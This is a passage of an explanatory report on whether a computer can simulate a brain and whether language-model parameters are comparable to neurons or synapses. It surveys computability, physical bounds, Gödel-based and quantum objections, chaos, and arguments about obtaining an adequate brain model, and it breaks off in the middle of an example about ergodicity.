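# Can a computer simulate a brain, and do a model's parameters compare with a brain's neurons?

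## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Brain simulation means using a computer model to reproduce something a nervous system does, such as the voltage in one cell, the crawling of a worm or the speech of a person. Artificial intelligence borrowed some of its early ideas from the study of nervous systems, and its best-known products are still called "neural networks", so people often compare the two. When they do, they tend to make two claims.

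One claim is that nothing in principle prevents a computer from reproducing what a biological nervous system does. Defenders usually appeal to the physical Church-Turing thesis, the conjecture that a universal computer can simulate any physical system to any required accuracy. A brain is a physical system, so if the conjecture holds, a computer can simulate a brain. Some critics answer that brains do things no algorithm can do. Others grant the conjecture but doubt that anyone could ever collect the information a simulation would need. A more casual objection is based on the record so far. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, remark in passing that the analogy between artificial and biological networks "is not valid", and that researchers still cannot simulate the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*.

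The other claim is about size. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have billions or trillions of parameters, and a picture that circulates online compares such a figure with the human brain's 86 billion neurons. The personal essay *parameters are not neurons* calls this comparison "fundamentally flawed", because a parameter is a stored number that stays fixed while the model runs, whereas a neuron is a processor. People who like size comparisons mostly accept this point and compare parameters with synapses, the connections between neurons. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), a researcher's blog post, does so explicitly. *Hostages* (2026) says the synapse comparison is the common one, but calls its own brain-to-machine comparisons "crude".

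### Neurons, units and parameters

A neuron is a nerve cell that combines incoming signals and sends out electrical pulses. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes how this usually happens. Neighbouring cells release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a small gap to the neuron's branched arms, or dendrites. Some of these chemicals make the neuron more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. When it fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels down its long tail, the axon, and triggers the release of chemicals from the axon's far ends onto the next cells. The junction between two cells is called a synapse. Its strength can change with use, which is a large part of how brains learn.

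A neuron either fires or doesn't, but how often it fires can represent a quantity. For example, maggots have a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that detects when the body has stretched too far. The further the body stretches, the more often the neuron fires.

AI researchers also call the artificial counterpart a neuron, but this report calls it a "unit" to keep the two distinct. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results together with one further number called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights and biases are the model's parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay fixed while the inputs and outputs vary.

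Take a layer with three inputs and two units. Each unit has its own weights and its own bias, as a course at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, sets out, so the layer computes

y₁ = f(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + w₁₃x₃ + b₁)

y₂ = f(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + w₂₃x₃ + b₂)

That makes six weights and two biases, or eight parameters for two units. A layer of m units that all read the same n inputs has m(n + 1) parameters, so adding inputs increases the number of parameters but not the number of units. Stanford course notes, in a copy kept at UMBC, describe a single unit that needs 3,072 weights to read a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 120,000 to read one of 200 by 200. The University of Oxford's *Neural Networks* (2025), a set of lecture slides, shows a small image classifier with 784 inputs and layers of 16, 16 and 10 units. It has 42 units and, by the same formula, 13,002 parameters.

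If anything in an artificial network corresponds to a neuron, it is the unit, and the weight corresponds to the synapse. Whether parameters are matched to synapses or neurons greatly changes how a model's size compares with a brain's. The tongue-in-cheek forum post *gpt 175bee* matches them to synapses and measures models in honeybees, at about a billion synapses each. By that measure, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model Davinci equals 175 bees, or roughly one hedgehog. If parameters were matched to neurons, the same model would equal about two human brains.

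Matching weights to synapses is better but still inexact. A bias belongs to a unit rather than a connection and works more like a firing threshold. The University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* page puts 5 to 10% of a typical mid-sized language model's parameters in the embedding table, which turns pieces of text into lists of numbers and has no obvious counterpart among synapses. A synapse also does more than multiply. *More than MACs* (2025) calls equating a synapse with one multiplication "undoubtedly reductive", but still does so to compare the energy use of brains and chips. Brains also have neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the responses of many neurons at once instead of carrying one signal across one synapse. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine, "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network."

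Some researchers still base forecasts on the synapse comparison. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) makes a "biology counting argument" that human-level intelligence may require 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps 10¹⁸ or 10²¹, because the brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses and its neurons behave in more complex ways than a model's units do. The paper leaves open whether models must grow that large, and its estimates span a factor of a million, which suggests that counting alone constrains the answer very little.

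### How both fields came to say "neuron"

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts brought the word "neuron" from physiology into logic. Their 1943 paper, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, simplified the physiologists' neuron until symbolic logic could describe it. Their neuron either fires or stays silent. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active together, unless an inhibitory synapse is active. The only delay that counts is at the synapse, so time moves in equal steps. The wiring never changes.

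Under these rules a neuron works as a logic gate. Suppose a cell needs two active synapses to fire. If cells A and B each have one synapse on it, it fires only after both of them have fired. Give A and B two synapses each and it fires after either one does. McCulloch and Pitts combined such pieces into a net for a known illusion, in which a cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels warm. Write N₁ for the heat receptor, N₂ for the cold receptor and N₃ for the neuron whose activity means a sensation of heat. Then

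N₃(t) if and only if N₁(t−1), or N₂(t−3) and not N₂(t−2)

In words, the heat neuron fires if the heat receptor has just fired, or if the cold receptor fired once and then stopped.

McCulloch and Pitts did not take their model to be a description of real cells. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that they admitted two of their assumptions, the absolute veto and the fixed wiring, were false of the nervous system. They defended these assumptions by arguing that any net without these features has an equivalent net with them. But they wrote that they did not consider this equivalence "a factual explanation" of learning, which does alter the wiring.

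According to Pitts's friend Jerome Lettvin, whom Piccinini quotes, neurobiologists largely ignored the theory, and the people who took it up went on to found artificial intelligence. The theory also entered computing through John von Neumann's 1945 design for the digital computer, which cited only the paper that set out the theory, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. Frank Rosenblatt kept the word "neuron" for the nodes of his 1958 perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting a weight on each connection.

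Historians still treat the 1943 paper as a landmark, and Abraham's *(Physio)logical Circuits* describes its place in the histories of cybernetics and cognitive science. But the paper has held up poorly as a description of the cell. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the framework is "complete rubbish" because nervous systems are not wired that way, and Tomaso Poggio, one of the founders of computational neuroscience, called artificial neurons "caricatures" of biological ones. Teachers now tell students much the same thing, as in University of British Columbia slides that say neural nets "certainly are not a model" of how the brain, or even a neuron, works. The shared word "neuron" reflects where the idea came from and is not evidence that artificial and biological neurons match.

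Writers also often misread McCulloch and Pitts's paper as a proof that networks of neurons can compute anything a digital computer can, a misreading that bears on the first claim. Piccinini shows that McCulloch and Pitts neither proved this nor believed it of their nets alone. They expected a net to match a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, only if it had an external tape to write on. The mathematician Stephen Kleene later showed that nets without a tape are equivalent to finite automata, a weaker class of machine. Any theorem about idealised nets would apply to brains only if brains were such nets.

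### What "in principle" can mean

The statement that a computer could in principle simulate a brain can mean three different things. One is that the brain's behaviour is computable, meaning that a step-by-step procedure could reproduce it to any desired accuracy on an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. The ordinary Church-Turing thesis does not establish this. It holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could calculate by following rules with pencil and paper, but a neuron is not obviously doing that, so the claim needs the physical version of the thesis.

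The statement may also mean that a physically possible machine could do the computing. This is a stronger claim than computability, because a computable procedure could need more memory than the universe can hold. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) names memory and the traffic between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating brains as large as a mammal's. As far as anyone knows, both are engineering problems.

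Finally, it may mean that people could obtain the right model to run. A program that would reproduce a given brain might exist mathematically without anyone having a way to find it. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limitation than hardware. Recordings of neurons firing are often not enough to determine a model's parameters uniquely, and nobody can yet tell what a circuit does from its anatomy alone.

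Each demand depends on the ones before it, so an objection to an earlier demand rules out more than an objection to a later one. A proof that brains do something uncomputable would rule out any exact simulation. A proof that nobody could measure a living brain finely enough would rule out a faithful copy of a particular person, but it would not show that brains are uncomputable. Either proof would establish a principled ceiling, meaning a limit that better hardware, data or engineering could not remove, whereas a missing wiring diagram is only a practical limit.

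Whether a simulated brain would have a mind is a separate question from whether a computer can simulate a brain. McCulloch treated them as one, holding that systems built like the nervous system "necessarily" show ideas and purposes because their firing mirrors logical inference. Piccinini expects most readers to find that step fallacious. One can accept that a computer could reproduce everything a brain does and still deny that it would feel anything, so doubts about consciousness do not show that a computer could not reproduce the behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their assessment.

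### Simulation and emulation

"Reproduce" is ambiguous. Following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish models that only match a system's outputs from models that also go through the same internal causal steps, at a chosen level of detail. They call the first kind "simulation" and the second "emulation". Ordinary usage doesn't always follow this distinction, and it is simpler to use "simulation" for both kinds and treat emulation as a stricter special case.

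Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the author's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the author's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one. Many different brains could have written the same diary, so training on it cannot determine which one did. The same reasoning applies to chatbots trained on the writing of millions of people. Their fluency shows how much of human output a machine can imitate, but not whether anything inside them works as a brain does.

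The phrase "at a chosen level of detail" matters because modellers choose different levels. One may use point neurons, which reduce a whole cell to a single voltage with a firing threshold, while another insists on separate compartments within each cell, or on individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on scales of this sort, and typical artificial networks rank near the bottom of several of them, with one type of neuron and no real representation of time. But the group also says that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Until that is known, two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it counts as an emulation.

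### Why neither claim settles the other

The claim about simulation and the claim about parameters are logically independent. If parameters cannot be compared with neurons, then one popular way of measuring models against brains is wrong, but a differently built program might still simulate a brain. Stone (2024) writes in *AI versus the human brain* that AI systems are not anything like human brains "yet", and nothing the critics of the comparison have shown rules out later systems that are. Conversely, a model with exactly as many weights as a brain has synapses might compute something quite different from what the brain computes, and even if the brain were uncomputable, it would still have a definite number of synapses.

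Solinsky and Pakhomov come close to joining the two claims. They cite work in which imitating one biological neuron took about 1,000 artificial ones, and suggest that this likely explains the failure to simulate the worm, even though current hardware runs models rumoured to have trillions of parameters. But if 1,000 artificial neurons can imitate a biological one, a neuron's complexity only makes the simulation larger. The worm's 302 neurons would need about 302,000 artificial ones, which is small enough that size can't be the obstacle. A likelier obstacle is that researchers don't know what numbers to put into the model, since the worm's wiring diagram doesn't record how strongly each synapse acts or how each cell responds.

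## Arguments from computability and physics that a brain can be simulated

The usual argument that a computer could simulate a brain has two premises. The first is that the brain is a finite physical system. The second, the physical Church-Turing thesis, is that a universal computer can simulate any such system as accurately as required. Together they imply that some program would reproduce what a brain does. They don't imply that anyone could find or run that program, and they don't settle whether the simulation would be conscious.

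Few people in this debate deny that the brain is a finite physical system, which fits inside a skull, contains a limited number of particles and works for a limited time. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that machines will never match human intelligence, but even they call themselves strict materialists, and they object mainly that nobody could obtain the model a computer would need to run. Someone who believes that a non-physical soul steers the brain would reject the premise, but most of the dispute is about the physical Church-Turing thesis.

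### Deutsch's principle

The physicist David Deutsch gave the thesis its best-known form in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), where he proposed that "every finitely realizable physical system can be perfectly simulated" by a universal computer operating "by finite means". In his sense, a computer perfectly simulates a system if some program makes the two indistinguishable to anyone who can only prepare their inputs and measure their outputs. If the system behaves randomly, the simulation has to produce each output with the right probability, but it doesn't have to match the system on every run. A machine operates by finite means if it works in steps and, during each step, only a finite part of it moves, the motion depends only on a finite part, and a finite rule specifies the motion.

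An ordinary digital computer can't meet this standard if physics is classical. A classical voltage can take any value in a continuous range, and there are more of these values than possible finite inputs to a computer. A Turing machine can therefore approximate a classical system but can't simulate it perfectly. Deutsch then described a universal quantum computer, which he claimed could perfectly simulate every real finite system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) notes that he made the claim without proof.

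Deutsch's quantum computer can produce genuine randomness and finish some tasks sooner than a Turing machine, but on whole numbers it computes exactly the functions that a Turing machine can compute with enough time. His use of a quantum computer therefore doesn't imply that brains could be beyond ordinary computers.

Philosophers now usually drop the word "perfectly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the weaker claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. It calls this the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis because Stephen Wolfram published a similar idea in the same year. This weaker claim is enough for the argument that a computer can simulate a brain.

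Deutsch regarded his principle as a claim about nature that could turn out to be false. He compared it to the conservation of energy, which no single observation can refute because the law doesn't specify how to measure energy. Such a principle gains support when every well-tested theory is consistent with it, and is refuted if one contradicts it. He also described a possible violation, in which a new theory predicts that some device can determine within a fixed time whether any given computer program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, which no Turing machine can solve in general. Nobody has built such a device, but experimenters could test one by running programs on an ordinary computer. If a program that the device had classed as endless stopped, the theory would be wrong.

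### The information a brain can hold

A different argument starts from the amount of information that fits inside a brain. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein imagined dropping an object into a black hole with as little energy as possible. If an object of a given size and energy could have unlimited entropy, this would destroy more entropy than the black hole gained, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. As Bekenstein (2005), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, states the resulting limit,

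S ≤ 2πER/ħc

Here S is the entropy, E is the total energy including the energy of the object's mass, R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Substituting E = mc² and dividing by ln 2 converts the limit to bits. For a brain of 1.5 kg inside a sphere of radius 6.7 cm, it is

2πmcR/(ħ ln 2) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁴² bits

For the argument to work, this number only has to be finite. If a brain can hold only a finite amount of information, it has only finitely many states that a measurement could distinguish. A finite table could then describe its behaviour over a limited time by listing, for each state and input, the probabilities of the next states to any chosen accuracy. A computer can follow any finite table, even one whose entries came from an uncomputable law. So the bound supports the conclusion that a brain can be simulated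 without assuming that the brain's physics is computable.

The bound is fairly secure. Bekenstein reported no remaining controversy about it for complete, isolated objects with weak gravity, and he answered several proposed counterexamples. In one, the physicist Don Page imagined a sphere divided into many thin conducting shells, each able to trap a photon. Adding shells gives the photon more possible locations, which raises the entropy but hardly changes the photon's energy. Bekenstein replied that the shells are part of the system, so their mass counts toward the limit. A shell that conducts well enough to trap light must contain many charged particles, and their mass raises the limit far more than the extra shells raise the entropy.

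It is less clear what exactly the bound limits. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) describes a version by Horacio Casini as proven and widely accepted, but adds that other formulations are viable and that Casini's doesn't perfectly capture the original idea. Treating a brain as isolated is also questionable, because blood and nerve signals constantly enter and leave it. Drawing the sphere around the whole person or the room instead gives a larger but still finite number.

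The bound of 2.6 × 10⁴² bits is almost no help in judging whether anyone could build the simulation. It is an upper limit on the information in a brain, and a brain surely holds far less. Landgrebe and Smith put the number of particles in a brain at roughly 10²⁶, so the bound allows about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ bits for each particle. A memory that stored one bit in each silicon atom would need a cube of silicon about 37 kilometres on each side to hold that many bits in total. The table would be far larger, because it needs a row for every possible state, and the bound allows 2 to the power of 2.6 × 10⁴² states. A practical simulation is possible only if most of the physical detail doesn't matter to what the brain does, and the bound can't show whether that is so.

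### Why continuous change is no bar

Voltages in a brain change smoothly, but a digital computer moves in steps. The simplest equation for a neuron's membrane shows why this matters little. Write V for the voltage above its resting level, and suppose that a steady current is driving it towards 20 millivolts (mV) with a time constant of 20 milliseconds (ms). Then

dV/dt = (20 − V)/20

The voltage rises quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches 20 mV. If it starts at zero, the exact solution is V = 20(1 − e^(−t/20)), which gives 12.64 mV after 20 ms.

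A computer can approximate this value without knowing the solution. At the start, V is zero and the equation gives a slope of 1 mV per ms, so after a step of 1 ms the computer sets V to 1 mV. The slope is now 19/20, or 0.95, so the next step takes V to 1.95 mV. The computer always overshoots a little because it holds the slope constant during each step while the true slope falls, so shorter steps reduce the error.

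| Step size | Steps needed | Voltage after 20 ms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 20 | 12.83 mV | 0.188 mV |
| 0.1 ms | 200 | 12.66 mV | 0.018 mV |
| 0.01 ms | 2,000 | 12.64 mV | 0.002 mV |

Taking ten times as many steps cuts the error to about a tenth, so a small enough step can meet any chosen tolerance. The equations for real neurons are harder to solve because channels in the membrane open and close as the voltage changes, which makes the equations nonlinear. Piccinini (2007) points out in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that most nonlinear equations have no exact formula for a solution. Scientists in every field rely on step-by-step methods to study them, and for many of these methods mathematicians can prove a limit on the error.

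In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing answered the objection that a digital computer can't mimic the nervous system because the nervous system is continuous. He agreed that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, and that a small error in the size of one nerve impulse could make a large difference to the next. But he argued that a digital computer could still imitate a continuous machine, and gave the example of a differential analyser, which solved equations with continuously moving parts and gave slightly inexact answers. The computer couldn't predict the analyser's exact answer, but it could give the right sort of answer. When asked for the value of π, it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely, and the questioner would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

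Turing was defending his imitation game, in which a judge sees only typed answers, so his reply concerns outward behaviour. It doesn't show that the computer goes through the same internal steps as the analyser, as an emulation would have to. The membrane calculation gives stronger support for emulation because it can track the voltage over time as closely as one likes.

### What the original Church-Turing thesis leaves out

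Many writers argue from the work of Church and Turing without using physics. The philosopher Searle (2002) rejects the idea that the mind is a computer program but still thinks that a computer can simulate the brain. He reasons that this follows "trivially" from Church's thesis, by which a digital computer can simulate anything that someone can describe precisely enough as a set of steps.

The thesis that Church and Turing put forward in 1936 covers only what a human clerk could calculate by rote, so it doesn't imply that a computer can simulate a brain. The philosopher Jack Copeland argues in *The Broad Conception of Computation* that Turing never claimed that a Turing machine could match every possible machine, and that for all anyone knows the brain computes things that no Turing machine can.

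Piccinini calls the mistaken inference the Church-Turing fallacy, a name he takes from Copeland, and finds what may be its earliest example in John von Neumann. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything a clerk could calculate. To apply it to the brain, one would first have to show that a clerk could calculate everything the brain does, which the thesis does not establish. Piccinini also criticises Paul and Patricia Churchland for writing that a computer with the right program can produce any "systematic pattern of responses". The answers to the halting problem are systematic, since every program either stops or doesn't, but no Turing machine can produce all of them.

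Defenders sometimes point out that Church, Turing and others defined computation in very different ways, yet their definitions all picked out the same functions. This is good evidence that they correctly identified what people can calculate by rote. But the agreement provides little evidence about what a physical object might do, because every definition was an attempt to capture calculation by rote.

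The argument therefore needs a premise about physics. Piccinini distinguishes two that people tend to confuse. Under the modest version, any physical mechanism that computes can compute only what a Turing machine can. This applies to the brain only if the brain is a computing mechanism, which is a question for neuroscience. The bold version extends this claim to all physical systems, so it would apply to the brain whether or not the brain computes. Piccinini argues that the bold version is false if taken literally, because a Turing machine can't generate genuinely random results and its inputs and outputs can't range over a continuum.

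Neither continuity nor randomness is a serious problem for simulation. The step-by-step method can approximate continuous quantities to any chosen accuracy. A computer can calculate the probabilities of a random process and use a random source to pick an outcome, much as Turing suggested for the differential analyser. The missing premise is therefore that a computer can approximate the physical processes that matter to a brain, including the probabilities of the random ones. Piccinini is wary of such claims because they become trivial if a loose approximation is allowed, and he denies that every physical system meets a stricter standard. Anyone who defends the premise has to say how close the approximation must be, and for what purpose.

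Even if the premise holds, it doesn't show that the brain is a computer, because it would apply equally to a stomach or a thunderstorm. *Computation and the Brain* accepts that a Turing machine could mimic the brain's inputs and outputs, but says that this reveals "nothing at all" about how the brain works. Piccinini objects that the bold version makes the computational theory of mind trivial. That is a good objection to using the physical argument to explain thought, but it doesn't affect the claim about simulation, since meteorologists can simulate a storm without supposing that it computes anything.

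### How well physics supports the missing premise

Logic alone doesn't rule out uncomputable physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an imaginary "accelerating" Turing machine that takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, the machine completes infinitely many steps in two moments. To solve the halting problem, it writes "0" on its tape and runs the program in question, changing the "0" to "1" if the program stops. After two moments, the tape shows whether the program ever stops.

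Real machines can't speed up without limit, and Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, based a 1980 proof on such physical limits. He showed that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a device can, provided the device obeys certain principles, including a minimum size for its parts and a maximum speed for its signals. But he excluded continuous systems, which leaves out the usual descriptions of neurons, and critics have found discrete machines that his principles don't cover. One is a hypothetical computer that uses gravity's effect on time to fit an endless calculation into a finite wait. István Németi and his colleagues argue that it wouldn't conflict with accepted physics.

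A 1981 result by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards is more troubling because it uses a familiar equation. They showed that a wave can start from computable conditions, obey the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation, and still behave in a way that no Turing machine can simulate. Nobody knows whether the starting conditions they used are physically possible. More recently, Toby Cubitt and his colleagues proved that no general procedure can decide whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Cubitt has acknowledged that the materials in the proof are somewhat artificial.

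A system can be simulated even if some questions about it are uncomputable. A computer can simulate another computer step by step, even though no general procedure can tell whether the other computer will ever stop. Similarly, a computer might simulate an hour of brain activity without being able to answer every question about what the brain would do if it ran forever.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis as an open question. But the premise about brains is much narrower, because a brain is warm, wet and small, without access to strong gravity or perfectly focused waves. Piccinini, who rejects the usual arguments from Church and Turing, sees little reason to think that neurons can use the exotic resources a machine would need to compute what a Turing machine can't. The processes that neuroscientists describe, such as currents through a membrane and the spread of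 chemicals, obey equations that computers routinely approximate. The premise is therefore well supported, though the evidence could in principle change. To overturn it, critics would have to identify something in the brain that computers can't approximate, and several have tried.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that mathematics already provides an example. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any system of exact rules for proving statements, provided the system covers basic arithmetic and never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct, for each such system, a statement usually called G that amounts to "these rules do not prove G". The rules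 can't prove G, so G is true.

Suppose a program captures everything a certain mathematician could ever prove. The mathematician can apply Gödel's method to the program and construct its G. The program can't prove G, but the mathematician can apparently see that G is true. If so, the mathematician can do something the program can't, and the program doesn't fully capture the mathematician. Lucas concluded that minds are not machines because the same argument applies to any program.

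The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the program is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then G is true. The program can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the program is consistent, and a program that simulated a human brain would be far too complicated for anyone to check. Hilary Putnam had already made this objection in 1960. Experts have also been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and Bertrand Russell then found a contradiction in it.

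Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they would accept on careful reflection. But that describes an ideal mathematician, while a simulation of an actual brain would have to reproduce its errors and changes of mind along with its proofs. Gödel's theorem sets no limit on a program that sometimes asserts falsehoods. Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. He hoped the first was true, but his theorem doesn't establish which is.

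### Quantum effects in microtubules

Penrose also needed to explain how a brain could do something uncomputable. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. In their theory, the proteins enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines several arrangements at once, until gravity collapses it into a single arrangement. Penrose suspected that no computer could calculate which one.

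When stray particles interact with a superposition, the arrangements combined in it stop affecting one another, a process physicists call decoherence. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that this would take between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in a brain, whereas the neural processes involved in thought take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds. Even the fastest of these processes takes ten billion times longer than the slowest decoherence. He concluded that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with the classical approach to simulating neurons.

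Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. When they put their own assumptions into his formula, the decoherence time rose to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. That is still too short, but they argued that ordered water and gel around the microtubules could shield them and extend the time to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds. Their correction to the model is fair, but their reply depends more on the extra shielding, which was a proposal about what cells might do. They did not measure a superposition lasting that long in a living neuron.

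Even if Hagan and his colleagues are right, that would not make the brain uncomputable. Long-lived superpositions would at most make it a kind of quantum computer, and Deutsch's quantum computer can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. Penrose's conclusion also requires the collapse of superpositions to follow an uncomputable law, and no experiment has found one. Tegmark's result matters more to how much computing power a simulation would need than to whether one is possible, since simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers can take an extremely large amount.

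### Networks with infinitely precise weights

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag described a way for a system to be uncomputable that doesn't involve exotic physics. They studied recurrent networks, in which units feed their outputs back into the network. If every weight is a fraction, such networks compute the same functions as Turing machines. Pineda (2019), in *The Mode of Computing*, cites this equivalence as support for treating artificial networks as Turing machines. But in 1994 Siegelmann and Sontag showed that if the weights can be any real numbers, including those whose digits never end or repeat, the networks can also compute functions that Turing machines can't.

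These networks can do more because a single weight can store infinitely many answers. If all possible programs are numbered, the weight can be a binary number between 0 and 1 whose first digit is 1 if the first program eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't, with each later digit giving the answer for the next program. The network reads the digits by doubling the number repeatedly. If the result is 1 or more, the digit was 1, and the network subtracts 1 before it doubles again. The network can solve the halting problem this way, but only because the weight already contains the answers. Deutsch, drawing on work by Gregory Chaitin, allows that nature could conceivably contain such a table of answers in the digits of a physical constant.

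The method requires impossible precision. To read the 50th binary digit, the network needs the weight to be correct to about one part in 10¹⁵, and each further digit doubles the precision required. Synapses are far less precise, because heat jostles their molecules and the channels in a neuron's membrane open and close partly at random.

Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that any amount of noise of this general kind, however small, reduces such networks to the power of finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. Noise blurs every value slightly, so values that are too close together can't be told apart reliably, and only a finite number of distinguishable states remain. Maass and Sontag showed a year later that with common kinds of noise, such as Gaussian noise, the networks can't even do everything that finite automata can. These theorems are about mathematical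 networks that work in discrete steps, so they don't directly prove anything about living tissue. But they show that any extra power from real-valued weights depends on perfect precision, which noise rules out in a brain. A digital computer with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton, so if a brain works like these networks, a large enough computer could simulate it.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. Piccinini notes that systems with more than two variables may become chaotic if the variables interact in complex nonlinear ways, and that a computer can follow the exact course of a chaotic system only for a relatively short time. Brains have a vast number of interacting variables, so an accurate simulation would probably diverge from the brain it copied.

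More precision helps little. If an error in one voltage doubled every 10 ms, an error of a billionth of a millivolt would grow to about 1 mV after 30 doublings, or 300 ms. Measuring the starting voltage a thousand times more accurately would delay this by only ten doublings, or 100 ms.

But the brain couldn't repeat its own course either. If someone could return a brain to exactly the same state and run it again with the same sights and sounds, random events in its channels and synapses would differ slightly, chaos would amplify the differences, and its neurons would soon spike at different times. So a simulation only needs to follow a typical trajectory, meaning a course that the brain could well have taken, with the possible outcomes about as likely as they are in the brain. Weather models already work this way. They can reproduce how often it rains in Paris in spring, even though they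 can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next year.

This agrees with Deutsch's definition, which requires the simulation of a random system to match its probabilities and not its individual results. That requirement also makes a simulation harder to check, because a few realistic runs don't show that the probabilities are right. Because of chaos, a slightly wrong starting voltage leads to a different course, but one the same brain might have taken. A wrong equation or synaptic strength can be a more serious error, because it can change which courses are likely. The simulation could then behave naturally but have a different person's habits.

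### Computable and efficiently computable

The physical Church-Turing thesis would hold even if simulating one second of brain activity took longer than the age of the universe. A separate claim, the extended Church-Turing thesis, is about speed. In Andrew Yao's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, if some device solves a problem of size n in time T(n), a Turing machine can solve it in time T(n)ᵏ for some fixed k. The Turing machine may be much slower, but not exponentially slower. Quantum computers may be a counterexample, though experts still disagree.

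A general description of n two-state quantum particles needs 2ⁿ numbers. Fifty particles need about 10¹⁵ numbers, and 300 need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If thought depended on large numbers of particles in a shared superposition, a classical computer could simulate it in principle but probably never in practice, and researchers would need a quantum computer. Tegmark's calculation suggests that thought does not depend on such superpositions.

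If the brain is effectively classical, the computation needed to simulate it grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts and time steps, rather than exponentially as in the quantum case. With steps of 0.1 ms, the membrane equation needs 10,000 updates per neuron for each second of simulated time, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁴ updates for 86 billion neurons, not counting synapses. This estimate assumes that the equation is detailed enough and that the right constants are known for every cell.

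## Arguments that an adequate model of a brain cannot be obtained

Some critics accept that a computer could run a model of a brain but deny that anyone will ever obtain an adequate model. Researchers would need the right equations for the brain's parts, the parameters for each part, and a starting state. Landgrebe and Smith take this objection furthest.

### Complex systems and ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, which behave in ways that explicit equations can describe. A complex system, in their sense, evolves, stays out of equilibrium and responds differently in different contexts. Its parts depend on one another, and its range of possible states changes. Their main example is a person living in a natural and social environment. They hold that mathematics can describe such a system only partly and approximately. Faster computers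 wouldn't help, because a computer can only run a model that someone already has.

The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. Take a set of possible states, a probability for each region of that set, and a rule that moves the system from state to state without changing those probabilities. The system is ergodic if every region that the rule never carries a state into or out of has probability 0 or 1. In other words, the states don't divide into separate regions with no path between them. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system the average along one course, over a long enough time, equals the average over all possible states. For a quantity X that varies with time t,

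lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

where E[X] is the average over all states. A process is non-ergodic with respect to X if this equation fails. One long record of X may then reveal little about the other courses the process could have taken.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics. Each round multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability.

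Average growth factor: ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

Typical growth factor: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

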